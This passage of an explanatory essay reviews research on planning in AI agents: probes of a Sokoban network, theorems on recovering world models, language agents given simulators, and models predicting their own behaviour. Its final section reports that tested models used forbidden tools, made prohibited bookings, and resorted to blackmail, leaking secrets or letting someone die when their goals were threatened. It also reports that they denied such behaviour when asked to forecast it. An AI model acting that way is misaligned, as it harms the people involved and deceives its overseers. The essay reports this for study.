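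A model-free agent has no such tree. It learns from rewards which actions to take, and no part of it is designed to predict the next state. It could still learn to plan if its internal activity came to serve the same function as the tree. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this happens in a network that plays a puzzle game. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms and evaluates possible courses of action before acting, whether or not it has a separate world model. Showing this requires evidence from inside the network, because a large enough set of learned rules of thumb could produce the same moves.

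### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target. The levels here have an 8 × 8 grid, four boxes and four targets. The player can push one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. A careless early push can therefore make a level unsolvable.

The network is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and these numbers form the network's memory, or hidden state. The network updates them three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each update a tick. An update to one square draws mainly on nearby squares, though the network also has a channel that spreads a summary of the whole board.

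Bush and colleagues trained the network on 250 million transitions (single moves and their results). It earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. After training, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen. Bush and colleagues also cite earlier work in which DRC networks outperformed MuZero at Sokoban, which is surprising for a design with no search procedure.

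### Reading routes from the hidden state

If the network plans, its hidden state should contain information about moves it has yet to make. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store this information square by square. For each square, they looked for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. They obtained the correct values by letting the network finish the level and recording what it did.

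They then trained linear probes to read these values. A linear probe scores each possible answer by multiplying numbers from the network by fixed weights and adding up the results. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers for the square in question and had 160 weights. A probe this small can't solve a Sokoban level, so if it predicts the agent's route, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to find that route.

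The agent never visits most squares again, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high for an answer only if the probe finds most of the squares where that answer is correct and rarely gives it elsewhere. The small probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the second layer for the four directions in which boxes will move, and between 0.80 and 0.84 on the third layer for the agent's own steps.

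As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the board. The smallest baseline probes scored zero on most directions, but their only input was what a single square held, such as a wall or a box. The comparison is fairer when both kinds of probe receive a 3 × 3 patch. The baseline then scored 0.40 to 0.42 on the direction of box pushes, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for the probe on the second layer. On the agent's steps, it scored about 0.34, compared with 0.87 for the probe on the third layer.

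The probes' success shows that the network has already computed much of the solution and stored it in a form that is easy to read. It does not mean that the hidden state contains facts missing from the picture. Sokoban has no chance element, and the trained network always takes its top-rated action, so the starting board and the network's weights together determine the whole game. A powerful enough probe could work out the routes from the board by solving the level itself.

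Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of upcoming actions, up to ten moves ahead. Even probes with 10,240 weights and access to a layer's entire hidden state did only slightly better than the baseline. The network seems to store its plan only as a map marked with directions.

### A route that the network drops

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, which tended to form routes from boxes to targets. The routes changed from tick to tick, and some of the changes look like a plan being rejected.

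In one hand-designed level, a box at the upper left stands near a corridor that leads down and then right to a target in the middle. At the first tick, the arrows take the box through the corridor, which is the shortest route but can't work. The agent has to stand to the left of the box to push it right, and once the box is in the corridor, it blocks the way to that spot. It also cuts the agent off from another box and target at the lower left. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces the original one. All this happens within six ticks, the time the network spends on two moves.

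The first route is a counterfactual, which the network represents but doesn't follow. In other levels, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, and later lead one of them to a different target. When the experimenters blocked a planned route with a wall after the first move, new arrows went around it. The network was less reliable when they removed a wall to open a shortcut. In some levels it switched to the shorter route and in others it kept the old one, perhaps because it treats some routes as finished.

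The arrows also suggest that the network searches from both ends. Some routes grow forward from a box, one stretch at a time, while others grow backward from a target until they reach a box or meet a route coming the other way. This method, called bidirectional search, can greatly reduce the number of sequences to consider. If every step of a ten-step route had three possible continuations, a search from one end would have to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while two searches that met in the middle would consider 3⁵ = 243 each. Sokoban suits the method because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

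The network also extends several routes during the same tick. It applies the same update to every square at once, so working on four boxes takes no longer than working on one, whereas an ordinary search program expands one position at a time. MuZero's tree grows only forward from the current position. If Bush and colleagues are right about what the arrows represent, training on reward alone has produced a search method that fits this game better than the one engineers usually build in.

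Their evidence for the search method is mostly hand-picked pictures, many of them from boards built to make the pattern visible. In a more systematic test, they made the network stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it fifteen extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those ticks, as expected if the network was still working on its plan.

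Another set of levels tests the same idea without any probes. Each has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and a second target on the entrance square with a second box right beside it. Pushing the second box onto its target earns a point immediately but seals the corridor. A search that works backward from the far end needs more time to reach the entrance of a longer corridor. Bush and colleagues built 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted how many steps the network had to stand still to solve at least half of them. It needed none for the shortest corridors, then one, two and three as they got longer. A rule of thumb such as "don't block entrances" would not obviously need more time for a longer corridor.

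### Changing the plan from outside

Bush and colleagues edited the hidden state to test whether the network uses these routes to choose its moves. A trained probe has one set of 32 weights for each answer. Adding the weights for "never" to the numbers stored for a square makes the probe classify that square as one the agent will never enter. If the network relies on the same pattern, it should change its route.

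The experimenters built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box could reach its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. The experimenters marked the short route "never" and put an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

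| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights did better than one might expect, though their results varied widely from one set to another, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's path. One plausible reason they did well is that almost any disturbance along the short path can put the network off it. The "never" marks may also work partly by blocking the path in this way, in which case the experiment would be weaker evidence of planning than the table suggests. When Bush and colleagues used only the arrows, without the "never" marks, the success rate fell, especially for the agent's own path.

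The result of a further experiment is harder to explain as the effect of a barrier. The experimenters took 200 levels with the sealed-corridor trap, none of which the network solves without extra time, and added a single arrow on the entrance square, pointing into the corridor, as if the network had already computed that the agent would have to walk in. When they added the arrow in the second layer, the network solved a large share of the levels. The arrow represented only where the agent would walk, but it also changed what the agent did with the box, as expected if the network checks its planned steps against its planned pushes.

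The same arrow worked much less well in the third layer, where an arrow on the box, pointing out of the way, worked better. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between walking and pushing before the third layer and settles the box's route in that layer.

### How far to trust the probes

Bush and colleagues trained the probes on the hidden state after the third tick of each move, but also used them to read earlier ticks, when the values may not yet mean quite the same thing. An arrow that appears at the first tick and is gone by the fourth could be a route under consideration or a misreading of a half-finished computation. They acknowledge that the decoded plans often contain mistakes, and they interpret most of these as stages of the search. The corridor experiment supports the general claim that the search takes time, because the delay shows up in the agent's behaviour,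 but it can't confirm that any particular arrow was a route the agent considered.

The probes also detect only what researchers think to look for. The researchers had to guess that the network would track pushes and steps by square, which was easier because its memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues point out that many other agents have no such layout. They found similar evidence in two DRC networks of different shapes and in an ordinary image-style network with no memory, and preliminary signs in a simplified Pac-Man. All of these agents play on grids, and the paper leaves open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

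Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, raise a more general objection to this kind of research. Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, the probe, or the two together. They also see a risk of circular reasoning in the interventions. Researchers alter an internal feature and conclude that the agent has a world model if its behaviour adapts sensibly, but an agent could be expected to adapt sensibly only if it already had such a model.

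The first worry is minor for a probe that reads only one square and has 160 weights. The second matters more for some conclusions than for others. Showing that changing the arrows changes the route doesn't require assuming that the network has a world model. The claim that the network predicts the consequences of pushes is an inference based mainly on the routes that were dropped. The probes never directly read out a prediction such as "if the agent pushes this box down, the corridor will be blocked".

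### A model that can be recovered from choices

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can reconstruct a model of its environment just by asking what it would do. The outsider doesn't need to probe the agent's internals or know how it was trained.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state and has at least two actions. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states must stay the same over time. The agent's policy is deterministic. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or in the next step, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. Goals can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

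The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy a regret bound:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

Here δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall short of the best agent's. If the best agent would repair the machine or find the engineer 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

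In the proof, the agent chooses between two opposite goals. Suppose a robot's "forward" command takes it up a slippery ramp with probability 0.7, and an outsider wants to discover that number. The outsider tells the robot to try the ramp ten times and lets it choose whether to aim for at most r successful climbs or more than r. The robot's first action commits it to one of these goals.

The robot can't influence how slippery the ramp is, so it can only choose the likelier bet. The chance of getting up more than six times in ten attempts is 65%, and the chance of getting up more than seven times is 38%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 6 and on "at most r" when r is 7. An observer who sees only this switch can work out that the probability of success on a single attempt is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow the range. The observer can repeat the procedure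 for every state, action and next state to build a complete table of transition probabilities.

An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two bets are nearly equal, so the switch is less precise. Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the outsider's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the ramp, with a failure rate of δ = 0.1 and a depth of n = 101, the error is at most 0.068. Increasing n to 10,001 lowers this bound to 0.007. If the agent is allowed a failure rate of 0.9, the bound is 0.2 at depth 101, but about 900 sub-goals lower it to 0.068. An agent that often fails must therefore still have a good model if its goals are long enough.

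Rare events are an exception. For an event that happens once in a thousand attempts, the error bound for δ = 0.1 and n = 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times the event's probability, so an agent can meet the requirement without knowing that the event is possible. The theorem also applies only to agents with goals of more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes.

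One experiment tested a version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents broke the theorem's assumptions because they always failed completely at some goals. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents could handle. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny compared with what a robot or a language model has to deal with.

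### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see everything. For agents that act partly at random, δ must be below one half. An agent that flipped a coin between the two bets would succeed half the time, which is always at least half as good as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, the agent has to favour a bet that is clearly better, and the error again shrinks as 1/√n, though the bound is looser.

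Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for an agent without randomness. Suppose the robot can bet either on getting up the ramp three times in a row or on failing once. If its probability of getting up the ramp is 0.7, the chances are 34% and 30%, so it bets on the three successes. Four successes in a row would have a chance of only 24%, so it would bet on the failure. These two choices show that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72. With these bets, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

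Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the result extended to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Since the goals have no deadline, an agent wandering at random will eventually make the required number of attempts at the ramp, even though it can't tell when it is there. The agent needs skill only for its first action, when it chooses the bet. To choose well, it needs to know the probability of getting up the ramp, but not how to find it.

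This happens because the goals refer to the true states, not the agent's observations. If they referred only to observations, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the hidden states. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking longer, because wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

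These caveats make the theorem less surprising than the paper's title suggests. The either-or goals test whether the agent knows certain probabilities, and an agent that does well on nearly all of them must have those probabilities in some form. Richens and colleagues can reply that nobody has to train the agent on these goals, because an agent that is competent at goals in general will be competent at these too. That is reasonable, but few real agents have shown competence at goals that require a hundred visits to the same state.

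### Containing a model and running one

Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy contains the information needed to simulate its environment. They say explicitly that the proof doesn't show that the agent uses this information for planning, so the theorem doesn't establish that capable agents imagine the future before they act.

A lookup table illustrates the gap. A planning program could work out the right action for every relevant goal and situation in the 20-state environment and store the answers in a table. The proof needs only about n either-or goals for each transition. With 20 states, five actions and n = 100, the table would hold about 200,000 opening moves, plus instructions for getting from one state to another. It would satisfy the theorem wherever the proof needs it to, and an outsider could recover the environment's probabilities from it. But the table simulates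 nothing when it returns an action, because the planning program did the simulating earlier, when it worked out the answers.

No computer could store a table that covered every possible goal, because the number of goals grows too quickly with depth. A compact network with the same abilities would therefore have to compute its answers. This makes it more plausible that very general agents do something like simulation, but it doesn't prove it, because a network might use shortcuts that never step through predicted states in order.

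The recovered model is also limited as a source of counterfactuals. It covers actions the agent never takes, which is what a planner needs. But as with the sprinkler diagram, the probabilities may not determine the direction of causation between the parts of a state. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent needs to know that direction to adapt to changed environments, but not to pursue new goals in the same one.

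The theorem doesn't apply to the Sokoban network. The network has a single goal, and its environment violates the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, since a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a world model in this network, and the experiments by Bush and colleagues don't show that the network could predict the result of an arbitrary push. They do provide evidence about what the network does while choosing a move, which the theorem can't. The network forms routes, drops some that would fail, performs better with more time, and changes its behaviour when researchers edit the routes. Unlike MuZero, or the language agents that can consult an external simulator, it has no separate component for doing this.

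A more direct test would change the network's predictions without directly editing its routes. If researchers could find the part of the hidden state that represents a corridor as blocked once a box is inside, they could switch it off and see whether the network again chooses the short route through the corridor.

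## Agents offered a simulator they may consult before acting

The Sokoban network has no separate part that predicts the results of its moves. Developers can add a separate simulator to a language agent, which is a language model that acts in an environment by writing commands. The agent then decides when to use the simulator to predict what an action would do. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, use such a simulator.

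One example is an agent trapped in a room. It can try to break down a metal door or crawl into an air vent, and it can't undo either choice. It simulates both options, finds that the door won't break and that the vent leads outside, and crawls into the vent.

### The loop

At each turn, the agent reads the record of everything so far. It outputs an action and a choice of where to try it, in the real environment or in the simulator. The program then does the following:

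1. If the agent chose the simulator, the program adds the action and the predicted result to the record. The real environment stays as it was.
2. If the agent chose the real environment, the program carries out the action there and adds the action and the actual result to the same record.
3. Unless the agent has reached its goal, the next turn begins, up to a limit of 15 turns.

The agent can include up to three moves in one turn, and the simulator returns up to three pictures, always including the last. Imagined and actual results enter the same record, so the agent has to keep them apart in its reasoning.

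The four action tasks were Sokoban, FrozenLake, Navigation and PrimitiveSkill. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a gift without falling into a hole. In Navigation, it looks for an object in a three-dimensional home, which it sees in first person. In PrimitiveSkill, it moves objects with a robot arm. For all four tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment in its current state, and the program ran the proposed action in that copy. Bad predictions therefore cannot explain the agents' poor results.

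The other half of the experiment used four sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures. These had no environment to copy, so the simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator that followed the agent's written request. Its output was sometimes flawed, so the action tasks are the cleaner test.

Qian and colleagues tested nine models under three conditions, with the simulator hidden, optional or compulsory. In the compulsory condition, they instructed the agent to simulate before every real action.

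### Which agents gained

The table gives average success in the action tasks, and how often each model called the optional simulator at least once.

| Model | Hidden | Optional | Compulsory | Action episodes with a call | Picture questions with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% | 0.9% |
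| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% | 0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% | 1.2% |

Six of the nine models did worse with an optional simulator, and only the two GPT-5 models improved. All nine did worse when they had to simulate. On the picture questions, the optional simulator changed no model's average by more than one percentage point.

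In their abstract, Qian and colleagues report that some agents used the simulator less than 1% of the time, that agents misused about 15% of the predictions, and that performance fell by up to 5%. The 1% figure describes the picture questions, since every model called the simulator in at least 7% of action episodes. The largest losses in the table are greater than 5%, at 8 points for Llama-4-Maverick with the optional simulator and 25 points for GPT-5-mini with the compulsory one. On average, about 14% of action episodes succeeded with the simulator hidden and failed with it available, which is close to the 15% reported for misuse.

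If the figure comes from there, it overstates misuse. In Navigation, Qwen2.5-VL-72B called the simulator in only one of 300 episodes. Yet 46 episodes succeeded only when the simulator was available, and 47 only when it was hidden. At most one of these 93 changes can be due to something the simulator showed. The others must come from the different instructions or from chance.

The usage rates imply 684 action episodes per model, and each model attempted each episode once per condition. GPT-5's average gain of one point could therefore easily be due to chance. Llama-4-Maverick's loss of more than 50 episodes is much harder to attribute to chance.

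GPT-5's results varied by task. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but fell by three points in Navigation. Looking ahead should help most in FrozenLake and Sokoban, where a wrong move can ruin the episode. When GPT-5 had to simulate, its success rate in FrozenLake was 91%, but the gain in Sokoban disappeared. With only 64 episodes in each of these tasks, the evidence that GPT-5 can use a simulator is suggestive at best.

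### The cost of a simulation

Simulated turns count towards the 15-turn limit. In Navigation, a simulated glance to the left and a real one each use one turn and show the agent the same picture, so an agent that skips the simulator there may be choosing sensibly. Low simulator use is better evidence of a mistake in tasks where the agent can't undo a move.

The limit also makes the compulsory condition hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulator calls in episodes that lasted 14.4 turns, which left it about two turns to act. Qian and colleagues conclude that forcing agents to simulate amplifies their weaknesses, and they say the number of steps didn't differ meaningfully between conditions. But in their own figures, GPT-5-mini went from 7.2 turns per episode to 13.3. Even an agent that understood every simulation perfectly would lose some episodes if it had half as many turns to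 act. Limiting only real actions would have been a fairer test.

The instructions may also have discouraged agents from relying on the simulator over their own judgement. They described it as "predictive, not authoritative", although in the action tasks it was an exact copy of the environment.

The experiment gave the agents better foresight than they are likely to get in practice, but most of them didn't benefit. Their simulator was a copy of the environment, including everything the agent couldn't yet see, so a simulated step through a doorway revealed what was in the next room. A learned world model could only predict what was there.

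### How a correct prediction goes to waste

Qian and colleagues trace the failures to three points in the process: choosing what to simulate, interpreting the result, and letting it change the action. They read 60 cases by hand and listed reasons the simulator helped or hurt. GPT-4o then labelled the rest by comparing each model's runs with and without the simulator. Its main label matched the human one in 82% of the 60 cases. The Navigation figures show that two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the simulator, so the counts of each reason are rough.

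A small FrozenLake board shows how each failure can happen. The agent stands in the top-left corner with a hole immediately to its right, and the gift is two tiles right and one down. The agent plans to go down, right and right, the example plan in its instructions. Suppose the agent hasn't noticed a second hole directly below the first. The simulator correctly shows the figure moving down and then right into the second hole. A safe route exists one row further down.

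The agent may never see this picture, because it is confident in its plan and doesn't consult the simulator. If it does, it may ask only about the route it already prefers. Qian and colleagues found that on the picture questions the simulator helped mostly by confirming a guess. When the guess was wrong, a request based on it could produce a plausible picture that reinforced the error. They suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them.

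The agent may also misread the final image, which shows the figure close to the gift. If it overlooks the blue tile under the figure, it could take this for progress. On the picture questions, misreading often started with a vague request, which led to an ambiguous video that misled the model further.

Finally, the agent may understand that it would fall in and still not change its plan. It might simulate the same route again, or keep planning until it runs out of turns. Such loops were among the most common failures in the action tasks. Episodes with more simulator calls also succeeded less often, which Qian and colleagues attribute to unresolved confusion. Harder boards would produce the same pattern, because they lead to more simulator calls and more failures.

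*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that operate desktop software. The experimenters gave a second model, the judge, the true future screens to help it assess the agent's proposals, but the screens helped little. In 2,116 failed runs, the most frequent error was that both the agent and the judge treated an unfinished task as finished. For example, a correct picture of a settings window with the new value typed in doesn't help if the judge overlooks that the agent hasn't pressed "save". These agents also had tutorials for their tasks, which left less for the simulator to add.

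Agents also overlook useful information from other sources. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), the experimenters left a file with the solution in the agent's working directory. When an agent found the file but didn't use it, it usually never mentioned the file. This happened in 50% of such attempts for one model on a set of terminal tasks, and in more than 75% for each of the five other combinations of model and task set. The agents almost never considered the solution and then rejected it. The problem with simulators may therefore be part of a more general failure to notice what matters in a long record.

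Qian and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5 and left out the Claude and Gemini families because of cost. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The desktop study shows that the problem wasn't confined to one set of tasks, but neither result establishes that today's best models would make poor use of a perfect simulator.

### Simulators that write text

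Many designers have their program call the simulator at a fixed point and pass on the result, rather than letting the agent decide when to simulate. The simulator is often itself a language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews these text world models, which take a state and a possible action and write out the state that would follow, such as a web page, a terminal's response or a user's reply.

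*Seer* (2026) summarises two early designs. In RAP, one language model both proposes steps and predicts their results, and Monte Carlo tree search, the method MuZero uses, explores the possibilities. WebDreamer predicts the outcome of each candidate action on a website, scores the outcomes and picks an action. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) uses a lighter design. The agent proposes one action, the simulator predicts the situation a short time later, and the agent keeps or revises its proposal. Such a loop ensures that the agent runs a simulation before acting, although the agent can still misread the result.

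Unlike the copied environments, text world models make mistakes. Li and colleagues cite a study in which these models predicted single steps in structured text games with about 99% accuracy. If errors were independent, a 30-step rollout would be error-free only 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). Less structured environments are much harder. *GlobeBench* (2026) tested 20 models as text simulators on 1,632 items, and GPT-6 Astra passed 49.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 26.4%, a score lowered by its refusal to answer 675 items.

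An agent that consults an unreliable simulator needs a rule for when to rely on its output. The navigation agent in *Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation* (2026) can call a video model before it moves. When the agent revises a proposed movement, the starting view, prompt and random seed stay fixed, so any difference between the videos comes from the change in movement. If a video is incoherent or inconclusive, the agent relies on its real observations instead.

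### Training agents to use foresight

Qian and colleagues doubt that instructions alone can teach an agent when to simulate, and they recommend training. *WM-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that operates graphical interfaces, with the simulator available as a tool. Early in training, the agent called the simulator about four times per run, often to check obvious actions. By the end it made about 1.8 calls, mainly when it was unsure of a result or when a mistake would have had serious consequences, and its average reward had risen. The agent seems to have learned when to simulate, but the rise in reward doesn't show how much the remaining calls contributed, since the agent also got better at acting without the simulator.

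In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train one small language model, with two billion parameters, to write a forecast before it acts instead of consulting an external simulator. The forecast describes what will probably happen if the model follows its current plan and estimates the chance of success.

The training has three stages. The researchers start with a large collection of records of agents at work. At random points in these records, they insert a summary of what happened later, together with another language model's estimate of the chance of success. The model learns to produce each summary from the part of the record that comes before it. It then learns to write its forecasts in a fixed format. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards it for solving the task, for naming milestones that later occur, and for estimating its chances accurately. The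 reward for an estimate q is

I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the model solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of success. If it says 60%, its expected reward is 0.36, while if it says 80%, the expected reward falls to 0.32. The model therefore does best by giving its true chance.

Ordinary training, without forecasts, gave an average score of 46.1 on seven sets of search questions. Teaching the model the forecast format and then applying ordinary reinforcement learning gave 47.0. Adding the first stage raised this to 49.1, and rewarding the forecasts raised it to 50.6. On competition mathematics, the full method scored 29.5, compared with 28.0 for ordinary training.

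Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model that learns only the format imitates foresight without being able to predict. The search results fit this conclusion, because the format alone added less than one point. The gain in mathematics was small, and the best competing method came within a point of it.

The milestone reward is also an imperfect measure of foresight, because a search agent that predicts it will look up a film's director can make the prediction come true by doing so. Some of what the model learns may be to forecast its own behaviour, or to stick to what it has announced. Zhang and colleagues say they don't claim full counterfactual reasoning. The model forecasts the result of the plan it is following, but not the results of the plans it rejects.

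### Uncertainty about the present

In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) respond to the findings of Qian and colleagues by offering agents a different kind of information. They argue that simulating the future is a poor way to learn what one doesn't know about the present. Suppose a driver wants to change lanes but can't see whether there is a car in the blind spot. A simulator could generate several lane changes that all go well. If there is a 10% chance of a car, five independent simulations will all miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The driver would do better to know that the blind spot might not be clear, and to look.

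One belief-based world model keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, and the agent can query it in plain language. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a home, the agent can ask where an egg is. If the egg could be in any of ten places, each starts with a probability of 1/10. When the agent finds no egg in the fridge, the fridge's probability drops to zero and that of each other place rises to 1/9. The agent can also check a proposed action with a separate simulator, which returns only whether the action is valid.

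Kumar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ALFWorld and two other text games. Agents with both tools outperformed the plain agent in every case. The gains, reported as curves of reward against number of steps, varied with the difficulty of the game. Sonnet could already do nearly everything in two of the games and became only slightly faster there, but access to beliefs helped it substantially in BabyAI, a grid game with a limited field of view.

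In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, but the egg was already in the can. The validity checker correctly identified which actions were valid but gave no information about where the egg might be. With only the checker, Sonnet searched cupboards, drawers and shelves until it ran out of actions. With beliefs, it asked for the possible locations, tried the fridge, the countertop and the microwave, asked again, and found the egg.

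Much of the help in this case came from information the researchers had built into the belief model about where the game can place an egg, which Sonnet didn't have. To test whether beliefs add anything to a good memory, Kumar and colleagues removed the probabilities for unseen objects and kept the record of what the agent had observed. The two smaller models then did worse than with full beliefs. In another test, some hiding places were much more likely than others. Agents that received only a list of possible places eventually did about as well as agents that also received the probabilities, but took more steps.

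The comparison doesn't show that beliefs are more useful than simulation in general, because this simulator couldn't describe the next state, let alone show how an action would change what the agent was uncertain about. Kumar and colleagues also wrote the belief models by hand for each game, whereas an agent in a real kitchen would have to learn where people keep their eggs.

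## Language models asked what they would do in situations they are not in

Qian and colleagues gave their agents a simulator that predicted how an environment would respond to an action but could not predict which action an agent would choose. The obvious way to find out what a language model would choose is to ask it. Developers would like to rely on the answers, because asking takes almost no effort and they can't build a realistic test for every situation a model might meet.

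Researchers can ask a model what it would do in a situation, then place it in that situation and compare its behavior with its answer. Because models vary from run to run, researchers need to compare rates. For example, if a model says it would give in 5 times out of 100 when a user disputes a correct answer, researchers can dispute 100 of its correct answers and count how often it gives in.

### Nine behaviours and several ways of asking

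Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made this comparison for nine behaviours in *Strangers to Themselves*. They tested six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

Three of the tests used multiple-choice exam questions to measure how often a model answered correctly, how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, and how often it picked an option it believed was wrong because that option earned more points. Two more measured lying under pressure and demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole. In the other four, the model acted as an agent. Blandfort and Pawar recorded whether it used a forbidden tool under pressure, whether it made airline bookings that its instructions prohibited, and how often it transferred customers who wanted such bookings to a human. They also recorded whether it resorted to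 blackmail, leaking secrets or letting somebody die when its goals were threatened.

Each test had several conditions, such as different exam subjects. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. If a model gives in more often on law than on chemistry, a good forecast is higher for law. A perfect match scores 1 and an unrelated forecast scores about 0. A model that gave the same figure for every condition also scored 0.

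In the simplest version, Blandfort and Pawar described a situation and asked the model in how many of 100 such cases it would take the action. In a paired comparison, the model read about two situations and chose the one in which it would be more likely to take the action. In other versions, the model predicted its behavior from the exact test items. Blandfort and Pawar also asked many of the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the tested model's behavior.

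| Source of the prediction | From a description | From the exact items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, comparing two situations | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (average) | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| The model, acting out invented scenarios | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The direct forecasts were almost useless. Llama-3.3-70B forecast that it would give in to a disagreeing user 0% of the time in every exam subject. On the forbidden-tool test, every model answered that it would never use the tool. A paired comparison gets around such denials because the model has to choose one of the two situations without giving a rate.

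Forecasts improved when the models saw the exact items, but the typical forecast still reached only about 27% of the correlation that measurement noise would have allowed. Describing the test procedure in detail without showing any items did not help, and it made the models deny discreditable behaviour more strongly.

### Forecasting and acting out

The last row of the table uses the tested model's behavior in scenarios instead of its self-description. A second language model turned each description into 25 short scenarios, the tested model played through each one twice, and a third model judged whether the tested model had taken the action. The prediction was the share of scenarios in which it had.

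When the model had only a description, acting out predicted its behaviour better than asking directly for a forecast, at 0.14 compared with 0.04. This might be expected, since acting out uses the same decision process that later produces the behaviour. But when the model had the exact items, the forecast was better, at 0.24 compared with 0.11. Acting out also used the most resources of any method in the study.

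Acting out clearly succeeded only in the blackmail, leaking and lethal-inaction scenarios, where it scored 0.56 and the direct forecast scored 0.19. Its score fell to 0.27 when the scenario writer could see the original items. The writer then copied their email-inbox format but usually failed to recreate the pressure that led models to misbehave. Models behaved well in nearly all of the copied lethal scenarios, although some misbehaved in up to 85% of runs of the originals. The writer that had only a description went straight to the decision.

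The result of a simulation depends on its inputs, as it does when people simulate one another. A scenario can resemble the real situation in many ways and still leave out what drives the choice.

### Whose behaviour the answers describe

Blandfort and Pawar claim that models' descriptions of themselves are generic. On their account, models have learned how AI assistants tend to behave, and report this in the first person.

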